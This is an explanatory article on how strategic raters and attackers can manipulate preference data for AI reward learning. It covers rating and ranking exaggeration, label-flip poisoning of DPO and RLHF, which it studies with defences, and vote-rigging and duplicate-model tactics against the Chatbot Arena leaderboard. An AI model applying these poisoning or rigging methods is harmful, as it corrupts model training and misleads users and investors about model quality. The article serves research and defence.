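A developer can also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting and discard the size of the majority, as many prominent systems do according to Halpern and colleagues. The fitted order then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many of these votes they win. In the running example, A wins two votes, B wins one and C wins none. Raters 4 and 5 can only narrow A's win over C from 5–0 to 3–2, which doesn't change the ranking, so they would need a third rater to lie. The Copeland rule isn't strategyproof either, but a false label has no effect under it unless it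 changes the result of a majority vote.

Collecting a single label for each pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF then respects pairwise majorities, so a response that beats every other one ranks first. But each majority is then just one rater's label, so a strategic rater decides the outcome of every pair he labels.

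### Why honesty pays when the system samples

Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a system that searches for the response with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead model a system that samples: each question the deployed system faces offers two responses, and it chooses each with its fitted probability.

In the running example, let the three pairs come up equally often. Predicted wins equal actual wins, so the system gives A 8/15 of the time, B 6/15 and C 1/15. Rater 5 scores the responses 5, 6 and 3, which makes the system's answers worth

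$$\frac{5 \times 8 + 6 \times 6 + 3 \times 1}{15} = 5.27$$

to him on average. If he falsely reports C over A, one win moves from A to C, and the average becomes (5 × 7 + 6 × 6 + 3 × 2)/15 = 5.13. The lie that halved A's lead over B costs him 0.13 rating points.

In this example, each label moves one fifteenth of the system's answers from one response in the pair to the other, so the rater does best by giving each of his three labels to the response he prefers, whatever the other raters do.

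The general argument uses the same condition on the slope. Let $q_z$ be the share of questions that are of type $z$, $\alpha_z$ the difference between the features of its two responses, $\mu_z$ the share of labels that favour the first response, and $\hat p_z$ the fitted chance of choosing it. The best fit satisfies

$$\sum_z q_z\,\hat p_z\,\alpha_z = \sum_z q_z\,\mu_z\,\alpha_z$$

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each rater's utility from a response is a weighted sum of its features, with his own weights $\theta$. Multiplying both sides of the equation by $\theta$ turns the left side into his gain from the fitted system, compared with always getting the second response. The right side becomes his gain if a randomly drawn label settled each question. The two gains are equal, and his label on a question affects only that question's $\mu_z$. Raising $\mu_z$ helps him if he prefers the first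 response and hurts him if he prefers the second.

The equality holds only for the total across the three questions. On A against B, the system chooses A 67% of the time although only 60% of the labels favour A, so rater 5 loses 0.07 points. He loses another 0.14 on A against C, where the system sometimes chooses C although nobody voted for it. He gains 0.21 on B against C, which offsets both losses.

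### Between sampling and picking the winner

The two papers disagree because they assume different uses of the same fitted scores. When a developer publishes only the top response, rater 5 doesn't mind C gaining a win, because C still won't be published. If the system samples responses instead, people see C more often after the extra win.

Chatbots fall between these cases. In the idealised form of RLHF, a chatbot chooses among all responses at once, and the training strength $\beta$ sets how much it favours high rewards. The table shows the average value of the answers to rater 5 when A, B and C start out equally likely.

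| Training strength | Rater 5 honest | Rater 5 reports C over A |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 5.22 | 5.16 |
| $\beta = 1.5$ | 5.22 | 5.25 |
| $\beta = 3$ | 5.11 | 5.27 |

The lie starts to benefit rater 5 at a $\beta$ of about 1.3. Above that, the chatbot gives C so rarely that C's extra win hardly hurts him, while the narrower gap between A and B gives him B more often. Halpern and colleagues warn that a large $\beta$ can magnify small errors in the reward. It can also magnify small manipulations. Rater 5's best set of answers therefore depends on $\beta$, even though the pairs and the fitting method are the same in every row.

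### What happens when the assumptions fail

The result of Wojtowicz and colleagues depends on the system facing the same mix of questions in use as in training, an assumption they list among their limitations. If raters compare all three pairs but users only choose between A and B, rater 5's lie about C lowers A's chance from 67% to 58%. This gains him 0.09 points, and C's extra win does not hurt him because users are never offered C. Reward models have to score prompts that raters have not seen, so some mismatch is normal.

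Linear utility holds automatically when each response has its own score, as in the running example, but it can also fail, for instance when the reward model registers only length. Such a model fits a single number, the value of extra length. Suppose A is longer than B by as much as B is longer than C. Rater 5 likes B best, but the model can't rank B first. He would rather it favoured long responses than short ones, because favouring short ones would put C first. His honest vote for B over A lowers the learned value of length. If he votes for A instead, the system learns a stronger preference for length, and his average value rises from 5.13 to 5.20.

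Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a designer can add features to the model until utilities are linear in them. They do not claim that the 15 features in their demonstration with chatbot responses are enough.

### Exaggerating by being consistent

The raters described so far always pick the response they value more. The Bradley–Terry model is usually interpreted as describing raters who sometimes pick the other response, but do so less often the stronger their preference is. For example, a rater who values B one unit more than A picks B 73% of the time. Under this interpretation, only the consistency of a rater's choices shows how strong his preference is.

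A rater can exaggerate his preference for B by picking it every time, which makes his answers look like those of someone with an enormous preference for B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when raters answer probabilistically, any rater can gain by acting more certain than he is. There is no best report, because acting slightly more certain always increases the gain, which approaches its limit as the probability of naming his favourite approaches 100%.

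The sampling system has the same expected value as following one randomly drawn label. When that label is his own, a rater who prefers one response by one unit gets it 73% of the time if he answers at his natural rate and 100% of the time if he always chooses it, an average gain of 0.27 units.

| How much more he values his favourite | Natural rate of naming it | Gain from always naming it |
|---|---|---|
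| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.03 |

Raters with moderate preferences gain most from manipulation. Those who hardly care have little at stake, and those who care a lot are already nearly consistent in their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the second point by showing that the departure from a strategyproof rule shrinks quickly as raters become more decisive. The gains in the table apply only to questions that the rater's own label settles, which are one in five in a group of five. If gains are measured in rating points, rater 5 would gain about 0.04 points on average over the three pairs.

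It is debatable whether always naming one's favourite is a lie. If a rater knows that he prefers B but picks A 27% of the time because he misreads or gets tired, then picking B every time just means avoiding mistakes, which any developer would want. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, his utilities are fixed, so a vote for B never contradicts them. He misstates only the strength of his preference, which he was not asked to report.

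The case is different if his opinion varies, so that he finds B better on 73% of days and A better on the rest. A vote for B on a day when he finds A better is false. But the developer sees the same labels either way, and couldn't detect the exaggeration from any single label. A developer who asks the same question twice to check a rater's reliability would reward him for exaggerating.

If everyone answers this way, the labels no longer record how strongly anyone feels. The sampling system then has the same expected effect as a random dictatorship, as long as each rater labels the same share of every type of question. This can greatly reduce total welfare when a few people care a lot and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case the system achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible total. In their data on kidney allocation,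 food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited because people's preferences did not follow that pattern.

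## How far one report moves a fitted reward under each format

In the running example, rater 5 can turn A's lead of 0.8 points into a deficit of 0.2 by exaggerating his ratings. If he instead falsely reports that he prefers C to A, A's Bradley–Terry lead falls from 0.70 to 0.31. The two leads are in different units, so these changes don't show which lie has the stronger effect. Five raters are also too few to show how the effects change as the number of raters or responses grows.

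The formats are easier to compare with a linear reward, $r(x) = \theta \cdot \psi(x)$, where $\psi(x)$ lists the features of response $x$, such as its length, and $\theta$ contains a weight for each feature. In the running example, each response has its own feature, so the weights are the three scores.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without refitting, how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s, at first to deal with outliers. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how each human label affects a reward model.

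Training resembles a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, where the ball's position is $\theta$ and its height is the total loss. Each report pushes the ball in some direction, and at the bottom the pushes cancel. If a rater changes a report, its push changes and the ball settles somewhere else. It moves far in a shallow bowl and very little in a steep one. In symbols,

$$\Delta\theta \approx -H^{-1}\big(\nabla \ell_{\text{new}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{old}}\big)$$

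Here $\nabla \ell$ is the slope of a single report's loss, which is the report's push with the sign reversed, and $H$ is the curvature of the total loss.

### One changed rating

Suppose a developer fits the reward to ratings by least squares, so a rating $y$ of response $x$ adds $\tfrac12(r(x)-y)^2$ to the loss. If a rater changes $y$ by $d$ points, the slope changes by $-d\,\psi(x)$. The reward of any response $z$ then changes by

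$$\Delta r(z) = d\;\psi(z)^\top H^{-1}\psi(x), \qquad H = \sum_j \psi(x_j)\,\psi(x_j)^\top$$

This formula is exact because $H$ depends only on which responses the raters scored, not on the scores they gave. The effect is proportional to $d$, which cannot exceed the width of the scale. If every response has its own feature and $n$ ratings, the formula reduces to $d/n$, as for a plain mean.

When responses share features, a single rating can have a much larger effect. Suppose a reward model is a linear function of length, fitted to ten ratings, nine of different 100-word responses and one of a 500-word response. The fitted line passes through the average of the nine and through the tenth rating. If the rater of the long response changes his score by 6 points, the reward for 500 words changes by 6, and the reward for a 300-word response that nobody rated changes by 3. If one of the other nine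 raters does the same, the reward for 100 words changes by only 0.67. A rater therefore has the most influence when he judges an unusual response.

### One flipped comparison

For a comparison, write $\delta$ for the features of the first response minus those of the second, and $p$ for the fitted chance that the first one wins. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is $(p-1)\,\delta$ if the rater picked the first response and $p\,\delta$ if he picked the second. The difference is $\delta$, whatever $p$ is. So

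$$\Delta\theta \approx -H^{-1}\delta, \qquad H = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\delta_j\delta_j^\top$$

A rater can't choose the size of this change, because the label can only flip between 0 and 1. The flip's effect on the reward depends on how different the two responses are and how much information the other comparisons provide about the same features. Each of those comparisons counts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fitted chance that one response beats the other. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.06 for A against C, where the fitted chance is 93%, so that comparison counts about a quarter as much.

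In the running example, the formula estimates that flipping a label from A over B to B over A would cut A's lead over B by 0.76. Refitting the model gives a cut of 0.70, which is enough to eliminate the lead. But rater 5 already reports B over A honestly, so he can't gain anything by flipping that label. He can still lie by reporting C over A, which would cut the lead by 0.49 according to the formula and 0.40 after refitting. The formula's estimate is too high because C's extra win makes its contest with A less lopsided, which increases the curvature and makes the fitted scores harder to move. With many raters, a single label hardly changes the curvature, so the estimate becomes accurate.

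Combining formats gives strategic raters another way to manipulate the fitted reward. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that once comparisons have linked several items, a later rating of B can reverse the estimated order of A and D, even though the rater wasn't asked about either. This can't happen if the data contain only ratings and each item has its own score.

### One reordered ranking

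A ranking of $K$ items implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four items give 6 and nine give 36 (*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, 2025). If the developer splits rankings into pairs, changing a ranking shifts the slope by the sum of $\delta$ over every pair whose order flips.

A rater who reverses his whole ranking flips every pair, but the effects partly cancel. With four items, the first loses three wins, the second loses one, the third gains one and the last gains three, so flipping six pairs shifts only four wins. Moving a second-placed rival to last place is more efficient, because the rival loses every pair that flips. With $K$ items the rival loses $K-2$ wins, which is two with four items and seven with nine.

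The developer may give each pair in a long ranking less weight, so that a ranking of nine items counts no more than a single comparison. This limits the influence of long rankings if the data also contain short ones. If everyone ranks nine items, it changes nothing, because it shrinks honest reports as much as false ones. Under the Plackett–Luce model, reordering a ranking of three or more items changes which items are left to choose from at each step. The effect depends on the current scores, so there is no fixed shift to add up.

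### How many raters it takes to reverse a lead

A rating lead is measured in points and a Bradley–Terry lead in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that A beats B), so their sizes can't be compared directly. Stretching the rating scale from 1–7 to 10–70, for example, would make every rating effect ten times larger without giving any rater more influence. A fairer measure is the share of the honest lead that a lie removes. Rater 5's exaggerated ratings remove 125% of A's lead, and his false comparison removes 57%.

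Suppose there are 100 raters instead of five, with 20 sharing each original rater's opinions, so 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. A's honest lead in mean rating is 0.8. Each of B's supporters can lie to raise B's rating relative to A's by 5 points, as rater 5 did. B overtakes A if more than 16% of all 100 raters do this (0.8/5 = 0.16).

When everyone ranks honestly, A leads B by 0.4 Borda points per rater. Each supporter of B can take $K-2$ points from A by ranking it last, so B overtakes A when more than $0.4/(K-2)$ of the raters do this. When raters compare every pair, Bradley–Terry orders the responses by number of wins, so the same threshold applies. The table assumes that A's supporters stay honest and that everyone honestly ranks any extra responses below A, B and C.

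| Responses judged | Raters who must exaggerate ratings | Raters who must bury A in a ranking | False comparisons needed | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | impossible (40 force a tie) | impossible | – |
| 4 | 17 | 21 | 41 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 17 | 14 | 41 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 17 | 6 | 41 | 1.1% |

Ratings are easier to manipulate than rankings when there are three or four responses, but harder when there are five or more. In the last row, comparisons are exactly as fragile as rankings if one counts raters, because six raters who each label all 36 pairs can supply 42 false labels. Counting labels instead makes comparisons look by far the most fragile.

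The crossover point is specific to this example. If B's supporters honestly preferred it more strongly, they would have less room to exaggerate their ratings. The threshold for rankings also depends on whether there are weak responses that a rater can place above A.

If A's supporters retaliate, A still wins under ratings, but C can again win under rankings. When all 100 raters put C second and their favorite's rival last in a ranking of nine, C wins with 700 points to A's 480 and B's 320.

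### Label flips in direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. DPO uses the same logistic loss as Bradley–Terry to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that a flipped label has the same kind of fixed effect here for log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi}$. Flipping a label shifts the slope of the loss by $c\,\delta$, where $c$ is the DPO constant that sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its starting model. The shift doesn't depend on $\theta$, so anyone who knows the features can compute it before training begins. For a neural network,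 the shift changes during training, so the calculation holds only near one setting of the weights.

The result gives a minimum number of flips an attacker needs to make training end at a particular $\theta$. The honest data push away from that point with some force $g$, which the flips have to cancel. If no feature vector is longer than 1, $\delta$ is no longer than 2, so one flip can cancel at most $2c$ and the attacker needs at least $g/(2c)$ flips. He may need many more if few pairs push in the right direction, and some targets can't be reached with any number of flips. Finding the smallest set of flips that works is computationally hard in general.

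The researchers used comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit. They picked 7 of 50 labels at random, calculated the combined shift that flipping them would cause, and checked whether their two search methods could identify the seven. Both did. The policy trained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained policy as from the intended target. In a larger test, they hid 10 flips among 401 comparisons. The researchers chose these proportions, 14% and 2.5%, so we can't infer from them how few flips would mislead a real system.

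Most earlier work also assumed an outsider who can flip other people's labels. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025), for example, considers a training platform that secretly flips its customers' labels about hate speech. Flipping all of these labels lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%.

### Trimming the pairs that matter most

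The size of the shift, $c$ times the length of $\delta$, is the same whichever response the rater picked. A developer can therefore find the pairs with the greatest potential influence without knowing which labels are false. A follow-up paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), proposes removing a fixed number of these pairs before training, or giving them less weight.

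A skating judge can keep her mark from being trimmed by making it slightly less extreme, but a rater can't keep a high-influence comparison in the data by changing his answer. He can still lie about pairs with less influence, which aren't removed.

The researchers trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons and flipped 30% of the labels. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table gives the distance (KL divergence) between each policy's answer probabilities and those of a policy trained normally on honest labels, where zero means no difference.

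| Labels | No defence | High-influence pairs removed | High-influence pairs given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% flipped at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 30% with most influence flipped | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| 30% flipped to reach a chosen target | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.320 |
| All honest | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

Trimming works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs that the developer removes. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes from losing 48,000 comparisons, and trimming leaves the same distance when every label is honest.

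Against the targeted attack, trimming was worse than doing nothing. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, so the developer discarded nearly 28,000 honest comparisons and kept nearly 28,000 false ones. A penalty for moving far from the starting policy worked better, cutting the distance to the honest policy from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming to the penalty cut it to 0.118. But on honest data, the penalty alone produced a distance of 0.069. In smaller tests on three datasets with 5% of labels flipped, every version with the penalty ended further from the honest policy than ordinary DPO did.

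The results also show that correcting for random errors can increase the damage from deliberate ones. One existing method, which assumes that labels are flipped at random at a known rate, performed best of all those tested when the flips were random, with a distance of 0.010. Under the targeted attack, its distance was 1.079, nearly four times that of ordinary DPO.

### Honest raters contradict one another across formats

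Honest raters produce many contradictions between their ratings and their comparisons, so a developer who collects both would have trouble using contradictions to catch strategic raters.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate chatbot responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, to compare the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. The two formats gave different results for about 60% of 500 pairs. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2%, the formats produced opposite winners, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

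The 60% figure overstates the difference between the formats. Bansal and colleagues measured 62.7% agreement between people on comparisons, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares one person with the majority of three others, but they suggest that changing the format adds little to the disagreement that already exists between people.

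The format people used to evaluate the chatbots still affected which one looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the comparison-trained system won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained one 39.2%, against 33.9% for the original chatbot. When people rated the responses instead, the rating-trained system came out slightly ahead, improving by 5 points against 4.3 for the comparison-trained one.

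Later work has found differences in both directions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings by comparing them and by rating them. When the experts were split into two groups, the correlation between the groups' rankings was 0.84 using comparisons and 0.76 using ratings. But the comparisons gave no way to relate scores across categories of painting. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that relative judgements are more likely to reveal a judge's biases towards longer responses or whichever response comes first. Similarly, in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), AI judges of speech preferred richer content in 57% to 85% of comparisons but showed no consistent preference for it in their scores.

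A higher correlation between raters makes an odd answer easier to spot, but if the raters share a bias, the answer that looks odd may be the unbiased one.

Influence functions are another way to look for false labels. Min and colleagues flipped 6.6% of the labels in a set of 15,000 to favour longer responses, then searched for labels that made the reward model worse on a small trusted set. This worked better than asking GPT-4o or using standard outlier detection. They also flagged 100 labels in the original data, and human reviewers judged 47 of them to be wrong, though a wrong label is not necessarily a strategic one.

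### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a real preference. When people rated nearly identical material more than once on a 100-point scale, 20% of the pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points in one dataset, and 36% did in another. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

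In the second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If both halves rated equally many prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. To raise the mean that much by exaggerating, at least 6.6% of raters would have to move from an honest 0 to 100, and many more if their honest ratings were closer to the top.

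So a rule meant to improve data quality can let whoever sets the cutoff move the result further than a fair number of strategic raters could. The rule also doesn't remove the strategic raters, because someone who wants every prompt classed as harmful and always answers 100 is perfectly consistent. Honest raters who use the middle of the scale have more room to vary, which may also partly explain why consistency is linked to high ratings.

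Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance. The study leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Both datasets consist of ratings, so the study doesn't show how often the same people would contradict themselves in comparisons or rankings.

### The missing experiment

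No published experiment appears to have compared how far strategic raters move the result under each of the three formats. In the laboratory experiments on means and medians, participants had a reason to lie but only ever reported numbers. Bansal and colleagues compared formats, as did the study of paintings, but participants in both had no stake in the outcome.

Calculations on real ballots can compare many voting rules without anyone having to lie. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) computed how often a group of voters could gain by misreporting together, in two collections of ballots with at least five candidates. Theoretically similar rules had very similar rates, but the rates differed markedly between the two collections. Like Green-Armytage's estimates, these rates measure opportunities for manipulation, not voters' actual behavior.

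An experiment with all three formats would have to assign an aggregation rule to each, so a difference between mean ratings and Borda counts, for example, could come from the rule rather than the format. One remedy would be to test several rules per format, including one that converts ratings, comparisons and rankings to an order before counting them. The experiment would also have to vary the number of items, which in the example above determines whether ratings or rankings are easier to manipulate.

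## Chatbot Arena: pairwise votes that decide a public ranking

Anyone can be a rater on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The operator fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and publishes the scores as a ranking. According to Arena, researchers at UC Berkeley created the site, and its first leaderboard appeared in May 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

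On the published scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison, but the leading models are much closer. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the top model only a 58% chance of beating the 20th, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. Neighbouring models in the top 20 are therefore about three points apart on average, and at that gap the better one wins about 50.4% of the time.

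Small differences in score can still be valuable. According to Hays and colleagues, consumers, investors and AI companies treat the ranking as a credible sign of quality, so a higher rank can bring a developer customers and funding. Most voters have no stake in which model wins, but a developer's staff, investors and rivals do.

A strategic voter on Arena would also have access to the ranking code, the scores and a fraction of the votes, all of which the operator publishes. The operator hides which models are answering, and a voter who can't identify them has no way to favour one. The studies of strategic voting below simulate voters who can identify the models, at least most of the time.

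### How few votes change the top model

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used influence functions to find the votes that most affect a ranking, then refitted the ranking model to check the result. In their main dataset of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, they could put a different model first by reversing three well-chosen votes, deleting five or adding nine.

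| Dataset | Comparisons | Flips | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Arena, images | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | none found |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | none found |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 55 |

The search stopped once it had changed 5% of a dataset. MT-Bench, in which experts judged answers to a fixed set of prompts, is the smallest dataset in the table but needed the most flips. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, also found it more robust than Arena, and think the likely reason is its expert raters and careful prompts. A simpler explanation is that its top model had a large lead, since seven flips were enough to swap second and third place in the same data.

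Huang and colleagues needed to delete only two Arena votes to change which model ranked first, and both were upsets in which a weak model won. An upset has a large effect on the fitted scores because its fitted probability was low. If a result had a fitted probability of 10%, deleting that vote shifts the slope of the loss nine times as much as deleting a vote for the expected winner would.

These flips and deletions show how fragile a ranking is, but they overstate what a voter could do. The researchers chose which votes to flip or delete after seeing all of them, and those votes may have come from several people. Oyarhoseini and colleagues describe flips mainly as counterfactuals, which show how the ranking would look if a comparison had gone the other way. A voter can add votes but can't delete or reverse other people's, so additions are the fairer measure of what a voter could do.

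Even the nine additions work only if someone can choose which models to compare. If the site drew uniformly from the 2,016 possible pairs of 64 models, a voter waiting for nine particular pairs would need about 5,700 battles on average, although he could cast less useful votes in the meantime. Someone who can choose the pairs has little need to vote dishonestly. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues let the higher-scoring model win every added comparison, nine additions were still enough.

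The table probably overstates how well the other datasets resist added votes. A new vote for the runner-up over the leader narrows their gap at least half as much as any single flip. About 92 such votes should therefore match the effect of the 46 flips on MT-Bench, and the search could add up to 167. But the search seems to have considered each possible new vote only once, which left it few votes to add in datasets with few models. Real voters can cast the same vote again whenever the same pair comes up.

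Changing which model ranks first is easier than giving the new leader a statistically clear lead. Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran a stricter test in which two neighbouring models had to swap places and end up with confidence intervals that did not overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as a swap alone. Between 22nd and 23rd place, the boundary they tested in the main Arena dataset, the number of flips needed rose from 1 to 12 and the number of additions from 2 to 26. So the smallest manipulations mostly reorder models that the data already could not separate. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst rank the model could have within the statistical uncertainty. Readers who check the spread would be less misled by a change of one place, but a company can still advertise that it is number one.

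### Voting on whatever pair comes up

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration with Arena's developers, used 1.7 million past votes to run a more realistic simulation, in which the strategic voter is shown random pairs. The voter recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when he thought it was present. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the voter had to go through 45,000 battles to cast them because the target appeared in only about one battle in 65. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 battles.

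He could save most of this effort by voting on the other battles too. Suppose he wants to promote A, which is just below B, and the site shows him B and C. He can bury B by voting for C, which lowers B's score. The vote also raises C's score, and A's score rises slightly because its past wins over C now count as wins over a stronger model.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a similar set of past votes. With 20,000 new votes and perfect recognition, a voter who used every battle raised his target by about ten places on average, compared with four if he used only the target's own battles. In one test, the target rose from 92nd place to 87th or 86th without appearing in any of the new battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

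Oyarhoseini and colleagues later improved on this method by choosing each vote for its effect on the gap between the target and the model it had to overtake or fall behind. Across their datasets, moving a model across a chosen rank took about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for the earlier method. These votes moved the model only one place, on much smaller leaderboards.

In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues published a broader test using just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They targeted each model in turn, adding up to 10,000 strategic votes (about 10% of the data) on random pairs. For each battle, a program tried both possible winners and kept the one that helped the target more. One model rose 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose more than ten. Every model below second place could gain at least one place.

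A voter doesn't need to refit the model to do this. Fleisig and colleagues also tried a rule of thumb of voting for the target if it was present and otherwise for the weaker model. The largest gain fell to 15 places, but the rule moved 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the more elaborate method.

Ten per cent of all votes is a lot to control, but many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or 2% of the data. That is still far more than nine votes, because these voters could not choose their pairs and usually had a wider gap to close.

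The models that moved furthest tended to have many others just above them. A model with ten others less than 20 points above it can pass them all with a small increase in score, while a model 50 points behind the next may not gain any places from the same increase. The number of places gained therefore depends as much on how closely the models are spaced as on how far a vote can move a score.

### Larger leaderboards and new models

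Fleisig and colleagues repeated their simulations with datasets from a quarter to twice the original size, keeping strategic votes at 10%. The largest gains hardly changed, so the number of strategic votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. This is faster than the square-root growth in Pritchard and Wilson's random elections because AI models differ in quality, and the better models' leads keep growing as honest votes accumulate.

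Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes. If the same proportions hold there, gaining two or three places would take up to 100,000 strategic votes.

A new model should be much easier to promote. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows the operator to list a model once its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Suppose a new model has won 500 of 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, and its supporters then add 50 wins. Its score rises by about 17 points, enough to move it up five or six places given the spacing between scores near the top. The jump wouldn't look suspicious, because a score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points.

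### Adding models and choosing prompts

A developer can change the ranking without casting a vote, by submitting more models. For each target model, Fleisig and colleagues looked for the existing model whose presence helped it most, then added ten copies of that model with the same head-to-head results. Copying a model helps the target when the target beats that model more reliably than its rivals do. Most gains were between one and seven places, but the model in 19th place rose to fourth.

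These gains depend on which models beat which others, and they would persist even with unlimited votes. Hays and colleagues describe a different advantage that comes from chance. If a developer submits two identical models, each receives its own random set of votes, and the developer can advertise the one that does better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) had already shown this on the live site, where one copy of a model ranked several places above another.

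If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies of its model instead of one, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues also simulated votes from the scores that Arena published on January 1, 2026. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy, and the gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair. The simulated voters were all honest and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

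Their remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. The operator then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose two copies of a model score 1,500 and 1,512. If the developer ranked the lower-scoring copy first, both get 1,500; otherwise, both keep their scores. The developer's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy no longer gives it another chance at a high score. Hays and colleagues prove that the remaining gain from extra copies shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair.

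A developer can also misreport the ranking of its own models. Suppose it has a slightly better closed model and an open one that could lead the separate table for open models. If it honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model would lower the open model's corrected score, so the developer may rank the open model first instead. Correcting scores separately within each table removes this incentive.

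Voters can also steer the ranking without lying, by choosing what to ask. Fleisig and colleagues identified the language in which each model did best and added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. Adding Hungarian battles moved one model from 33rd to 18th place, and adding Croatian ones moved another from 38th to 23rd. Choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics worked nearly as well, with gains of up to 14 places. Combining added models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places, although only nine models gained more than ten.

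Strategyproofness does not rule out this tactic, because raters can use it while voting truthfully every time. Laboratory experiments and paid annotation usually give raters a fixed set of items, but Arena lets them write the questions.

### Three possible defences

Fleisig and colleagues tested a defence based on the Dowdall rule, the harmonic version of the Borda count that Nauru uses. Arena voters do not submit full rankings, so the researchers first ranked the models by their head-to-head results and then gave each win by the model in place $r$ a weight of

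$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

With $\beta = 0$ every win counts equally, as it does now. With $\beta = 0.75$ a win by the top model counts about 3.5 times as much as one by the model in 20th place. The table shows how many places models could gain from ten added copies. Its last column gives the approximate number of model pairs, out of 1,485, whose order changes under the new weights, calculated from the rank correlations in the paper.

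| $\beta$ | Largest gain | Average gain | Pairs reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues favour 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average gain. A value of 0.5 lowers both and changes the honest ranking less, so it may be better for an operator worried about many small manipulations. Full harmonic weights greatly increase the average gain.

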